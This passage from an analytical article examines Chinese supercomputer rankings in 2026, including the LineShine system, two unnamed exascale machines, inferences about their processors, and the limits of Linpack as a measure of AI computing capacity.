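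Divisibility alone would be weak evidence, since 15,974,400 has many factors. It also equals 61,440 times 260, the number of cores in TaihuLight's older chip, but 61,440 of those chips would have a peak of 188 petaflops, far below the listed 620. Tianhe-3's processor has 1,648 cores, a number that doesn't divide the total evenly.

Peak speed supports the Sunway reading, though less neatly. Dividing 620 petaflops by 40,960 chips gives 15.1 teraflops per chip, about 8 percent more than the 14 teraflops reported for OceanLight's. *TensorMD* (2023), which calls the 390-core chip SW39000, gives a clock speed of 2.15 gigahertz. With 512-bit arithmetic, each of the 384 computing cores can complete 16 operations per cycle, so the chip would reach about 13.2 teraflops at that speed. Reaching 15.1 would take a clock speed of 2.4 to 2.5 gigahertz. That is plausible for chips installed two years later,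 but none of these papers describes a faster version.

Tom's Hardware guessed in 2023 that the leader probably used recent American GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, bought through unofficial channels. Its article counts four CPU+GPU systems in the top five, but its table lists only the second, third and fifth machines as CPU+GPU. The leader was also more efficient than those three, at 78.7 percent against 51 to 53. This alone doesn't rule out American GPUs, because well-tuned machines that use them can be as efficient. Nvidia's Selene, with A100 GPUs, reached 80 percent on the November 2021 TOP500.

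Peak per core is a better test of the guess. The leader has 38.8 gigaflops per core, close to OceanLight's 35.8. On the TOP500, Frontier, which uses AMD GPUs, has 193, and Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100s, has 754. The three unnamed GPU machines in China have about 845. An ordinary 64-core AMD processor running at 2.45 gigahertz could come close to the leader's figure without GPUs, at about 39 gigaflops per core. But the machine would need 249,600 of these processors, and they wouldn't fit the description "heterogeneous", which suits a Sunway chip because it has separate managing and computing cores.

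The location also fits, since the list places the leader at an unspecified supercomputing center, while the three GPU machines belong to network companies. It is still quite possible that those three use American chips.

However, insideHPC, working from a machine translation, reports that the top-ranked machine has 160,000 CPUs, which would mean about 100 cores per CPU. The CPU figure is probably a misreading of the core count, which is close to 16 million.

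The leader very probably runs on the same type of processor as OceanLight, though this is inferred from the list's numbers. Those numbers don't establish where the machine is, or whether it is a separate computer or part of OceanLight, which has more than two and a half times as many processors. The 2023 installation date and the higher peak performance per chip favor a separate machine, but the date is weak evidence because the compilers once listed a machine from 2010 as new in 2018.

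## The 2026 edition: three exascale machines, two of them unnamed

The compilers released the 2026 China TOP100 in Beijing on 15 November, a day before the TOP500 came out in Chicago. It was the first edition to include exascale machines, with three on the list. LineShine, which had led the TOP500 since June, came first with a Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops. Two unnamed systems followed, with 1.322 and 1.195 exaflops. Yuan Liang, who presented the results, said that China had entered the exascale era.

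*2026中国高性能计算机TOP100榜单发布* (Zhao, 2026) describes seven of the top ten entries, which the table shows. The scores for TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A come from earlier editions.

| Place | Machine | Score (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine, Shenzhen | 2,198 |
| 2 | Unnamed: "server provider", computing center | 1,322 |
| 3 | Unnamed: "server provider", computing center | 1,195 |
| 4 | Unnamed: supercomputing center (the leader from 2023 to 2025) | 487.94 |
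| 6 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 |
| 8 | Tianhe-2A | 61.4 |
| 10 | China Telecom cloud cluster | 18.36 |

These places leave no room for one of the older unnamed machines. In 2024, two systems with 208 and 125 petaflops stood between the 488-petaflops leader and TaihuLight. In 2026 only one place, fifth, lies between that leader and TaihuLight. The owner of one machine may have retired it or built it into a larger system. Or the list's compilers may have merged the two into one entry, as they used to do with identical machines at one site. The two have almost the same peak performance per core, and their combined score of 333 petaflops would fit fifth place. The third of the older GPU machines, with 87 petaflops, still fits in seventh.

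### LineShine and China's return to the TOP500

LineShine (灵晟, Lingsheng) is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and was built by the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. Hardware work started in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). TOP500 gives 2025 as the installation year, though neither it nor the China HPC TOP100 included the machine that year.

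LineShine has no GPUs and gets all its speed from 45,360 LX2 processors, each with 304 Arm-type cores running at 1.55 gigahertz. Every core contains a unit for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the time in both Linpack and neural networks. The machine's peak of 2,736 petaflops works out to 128 operations per core per cycle, four times as many as the Intel Xeon Gold 6148 and eight times as many as a computing core in OceanLight. LineShine's peak per core, 198 gigaflops, is in the same range as that of Frontier, which gets most of its speed from GPUs.

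Ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough to keep these units busy. Each LX2 therefore has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the same package, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second, and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside it. Science and Technology Daily's *中国超算重回世界之巅* (2026) describes the fast memory as the first of its kind made in China. The accelerator is part of the processor, so data doesn't have to travel to a separate chip. Lu Yutong, the chief designer, calls this approach "online acceleration."

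The Linpack result passes a simple check. The system solved 37,647,359 equations, which takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflops. The matrix fills 11.3 petabytes, which fits within the roughly 13 petabytes that Dongarra gives for the machine's total memory. LineShine also leads HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, with 22.0 petaflops against El Capitan's 17.4, so its builders probably didn't design it only for Linpack. Zhao's *“灵晟”超算蝉联全球超算双第一* (2026) reports about 1,600 registered users by November.

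Before LineShine took first place in June, Jon Peddie Research (2026) had already written about Shenzhen's plan for a machine of 2 exaflops with LX2 processors, though it treated the figure as a claim that nobody had verified. TechSpot therefore went a little too far in calling LineShine's first place a surprise debut by a previously unannounced machine. The surprise was that China submitted a result. Dongarra had said in 2024 that his Chinese colleagues were not permitted to do so, and as late as November 2025 The Next Platform wrote that China's national laboratories "all boycott the Top500".

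None of these sources explains who changed the policy, or whether it changed for other machines. Experts told Reuters, for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer, but race not geared for AI work* (2026), that the result may be better evidence of Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its place in the AI race. LineShine suits that purpose better than a machine with foreign chips would. But Dongarra notes that the disclosure omits the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process, and those are the facts most useful to anyone drawing up sanctions. If fear of sanctions caused the earlier silence, these omissions let Shenzhen publish a score without exposing its suppliers.

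China's return to the TOP500 has so far been limited. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones in November 2026, with the Chinese total down from 63 two years earlier. The China Telecom cluster was one of the few newcomers. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) identifies its chips as C86 7493 processors from Hygon and C588 accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese chipmakers. Hygon's chips had last entered the ranking in 2018. China Telecom therefore named its Chinese suppliers, while the owners of the two exascale machines a few places above it did not name theirs.

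### The two unnamed exascale machines

At 1.322 and 1.195 exaflops, the unnamed machines would have ranked fourth and fifth on the November TOP500, behind Frontier and ahead of Aurora, but they weren't on the list. TOP500's *TOP500 Leadership Holds Steady as New System Turnover Falls to a Historic Low* (2026) reports an unchanged top ten and no other big system from China.

OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are the two Chinese exascale machines known from scientific papers. The second-placed machine's score is within 2 percent of David Kahaner's estimate for Tianhe-3, but the third-placed machine's score is 14 percent above his estimate for OceanLight.

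Peak speeds from the papers give a slightly different picture. If the third-placed machine were OceanLight, with a peak of 1.505 exaflops, its efficiency would be 79 percent, close to the 78.7 percent of the 488-petaflops machine, which very probably uses the same type of chip. If the second-placed machine were Tianhe-3, with a peak of 1.6 exaflops, its efficiency would be 83 percent. That seems high for a Tianhe machine, since Tianhe-2A reached only 61 percent, but the published peak for Tianhe-3 is doubtful.

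These matches are suggestive at best, because almost any machine of this class would score between 1 and 2 exaflops. There are also other candidates. Dongarra once estimated that China had a 2-exaflop machine with Hygon processors. Zhidongxi's *中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？* (2026) describes the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards that went into service in Zhengzhou in July 2026. The cluster could match either score with 12 or 13 teraflops per card, less than twice the peak of Nvidia's V100 from 2017. But it gets plenty of publicity under its own name, so it would be odd for the list to leave it unnamed.

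The site description is little help. A "computing center" sounds more like a commercial or AI facility than a national supercomputing center, where one would expect to find OceanLight and Tianhe-3, but the compilers use these labels loosely. A core count would be far more useful, since the core count of the 488-petaflops machine pointed to a Sunway chip, but Zhao gives none for the two new machines.

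### Counting machines and counting performance

LineShine accounts for 36 percent of the list's total performance, which puts the total at about 6.1 exaflops. The 38.49 percent share held by supercomputing centers supports this estimate. LineShine, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A together score 2,353 petaflops. If the list counts all three as supercomputing center machines, as it did the last two in 2019, the total is at least 6.11 exaflops.

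The 2026 total is more than four times the 1.406 exaflops of 2024. The three exascale machines account for 4.715 exaflops, and the other 97 for about 1.4, roughly as much as the entire 2024 list. Nearly all the growth in two years therefore comes from three machines, and more than half of it from the two that nobody has identified.

Market shares depend even more on what one counts:

| Maker | Share of performance (%) | Performance (petaflops, approximate) |
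|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed makers | 57.76 | 3,530 |
| National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen (LineShine) | 36 | 2,198 |
| Lenovo | 2.01 | 123 |
| National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology | 1.56 | 95 |
| NUDT | 1.10 | 67 |

Lenovo has the most systems, with 42. They average 2.9 petaflops, about the score of the slowest machine on the TOP500, and LineShine alone is almost eighteen times as fast as all of them together. A count of machines describes the ordinary market for clusters fairly well, as long as manufacturers keep submitting them, but it is nearly useless as a measure of national capacity, which now depends on a handful of systems. The share of performance has the opposite weakness, because one decision to list or withhold a large machine can change every percentage in the table, even if nobody has built or switched off a computer.

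China has 3.6 percent of the systems on the TOP500, but one of them, LineShine, provides 11 percent of the list's total of 19.57 exaflops. Adding the two unnamed exascale machines would raise that total by 13 percent.

### What the list reveals about AI computing

The largest field of use on the 2026 list is "computing services", with 57.61 percent of performance. Zhao says this category covers large-model training, scientific and engineering computing, and big-data analysis. Its share mostly reflects the compilers' decision to put the unnamed machines there, so it does not show that AI has taken over Chinese supercomputing.

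The two unnamed exascale machines and the 488-petaflops machine fit only under computing services, because the other categories' shares leave no room for them. LineShine, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A use up nearly all of the supercomputing centers' 38.49 percent. Scientific computing has 2.36 percent, and everything else outside computing services comes to about 1.5 percent. The 488-petaflops machine alone makes up 8 percent of the list, so it must fall under computing services even though the list places it at a supercomputing center. Together, the three machines provide about 85 percent of the category's performance. Since one of them very probably runs on a Sunway chip from a line built for scientific supercomputers, the "computing services" label is poor evidence that a machine trains AI models.

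Yuan also reported that the number of systems with Nvidia GPUs had fallen for six years in a row, to 24. That number must have been at least 30 in 2020, so it was higher than the 27 systems with accelerators of any kind that Zhang and colleagues counted in 2019. American export controls, the arrival of Chinese accelerators such as MetaX's, and a growing reluctance to admit to owning Nvidia chips would each produce such a decline. A count of systems can't separate these causes, and it gives a cluster with a few dozen GPUs the same weight as one with thousands.

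The benchmark is a deeper problem. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic because small rounding errors can ruin a long scientific calculation. Neural networks need much less precision, and developers usually train them with 16 bits or fewer. A chip designer who cares mainly about AI can devote most of the chip's area to low-precision units and leave very little for 64-bit work. A large cluster of such chips might be excellent for training models and still get a mediocre Linpack score.

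LineShine and El Capitan both have a 64-bit peak of about 2.74 exaflops. LineShine scores higher on Linpack because it uses more of that peak. According to TOP500, El Capitan scores higher on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that lets a machine do most of the calculation at low precision and then refine the answer, which Linpack's rules forbid.

| Machine | Linpack (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
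| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |

The reason is the LX2 processor, which is only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, so the whole machine has a 16-bit peak of about 10.9 exaflops. SoftBank's CHIE-4, by contrast, ran HPL-MxP 24.4 times as fast as Linpack. HPL-MxP doesn't test AI training, but it comes closer than Linpack does. Several of the teams that used LineShine for Gordon Bell submissions ran AI work on it, but its first place doesn't measure how much AI computing China has.

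Many AI clusters also never appear on either list because their owners don't need a Linpack score. A company that rents out its accelerators or trains its own models would have to take a cluster out of service to run the test, and the result would mean little to its customers. This happens outside China too, and The Next Platform cites the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as one example.

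The November 2026 TOP500 had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and its total performance rose just 4.4 percent in six months. Weng (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, contrasts this with estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Weng reports that the TOP500's organizers think growth has moved to "AI factories".

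### The 2019 forecast and its outcome

The compilers based their 2019 forecast on the peak speeds of earlier top-ranked machines. They thought the real machines might take a year or two longer, so the table compares both the published forecast and a version with that delay added against what had become public by November 2026.

| Peak speed | Forecast | With one or two years added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
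| 1 exaflops | 2020–2021 | 2021–2023 | OceanLight in 2021, from scientific papers; 2026 on the China TOP100 |
| 10 exaflops | 2022–2023 | 2023–2025 | No disclosed machine |
| 100 exaflops | 2024–2025 | 2025–2027 | No disclosed machine |

The first forecast came true, but not on the list, where the highest peak was still 620 petaflops in 2025. The second failed even with the compilers' allowance. LineShine, at 2.7 exaflops, has a little over a quarter of the speed they expected by 2025 at the latest. With the allowance, the third could still come true by 2027, but that would require a machine 37 times as fast as LineShine.

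Secrecy is a poor explanation for the missed forecast, although it could hide a Chinese machine with a peak of 10 exaflops. No country has put a machine that fast on the TOP500, and El Capitan's peak is about the same as LineShine's. The forecast also required faster growth, since going from 1 to 100 exaflops in four years takes a 3.2-fold increase each year, and the top score on the list had grown about 2.3-fold a year between 2002 and 2016. From TaihuLight in 2016 to LineShine in 2026, the highest disclosed peak grew only 1.4-fold a year.

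Electricity is a large part of the difficulty. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. At the same power per unit of peak speed, a 10-exaflops machine would need about 154 megawatts and a 100-exaflops machine about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. These speeds are easier to reach at lower precision, and LineShine does pass 10 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. But the compilers had extrapolated from 64-bit peaks, and by that measure their forecasts for every milestone after 1 exaflops were wrong.
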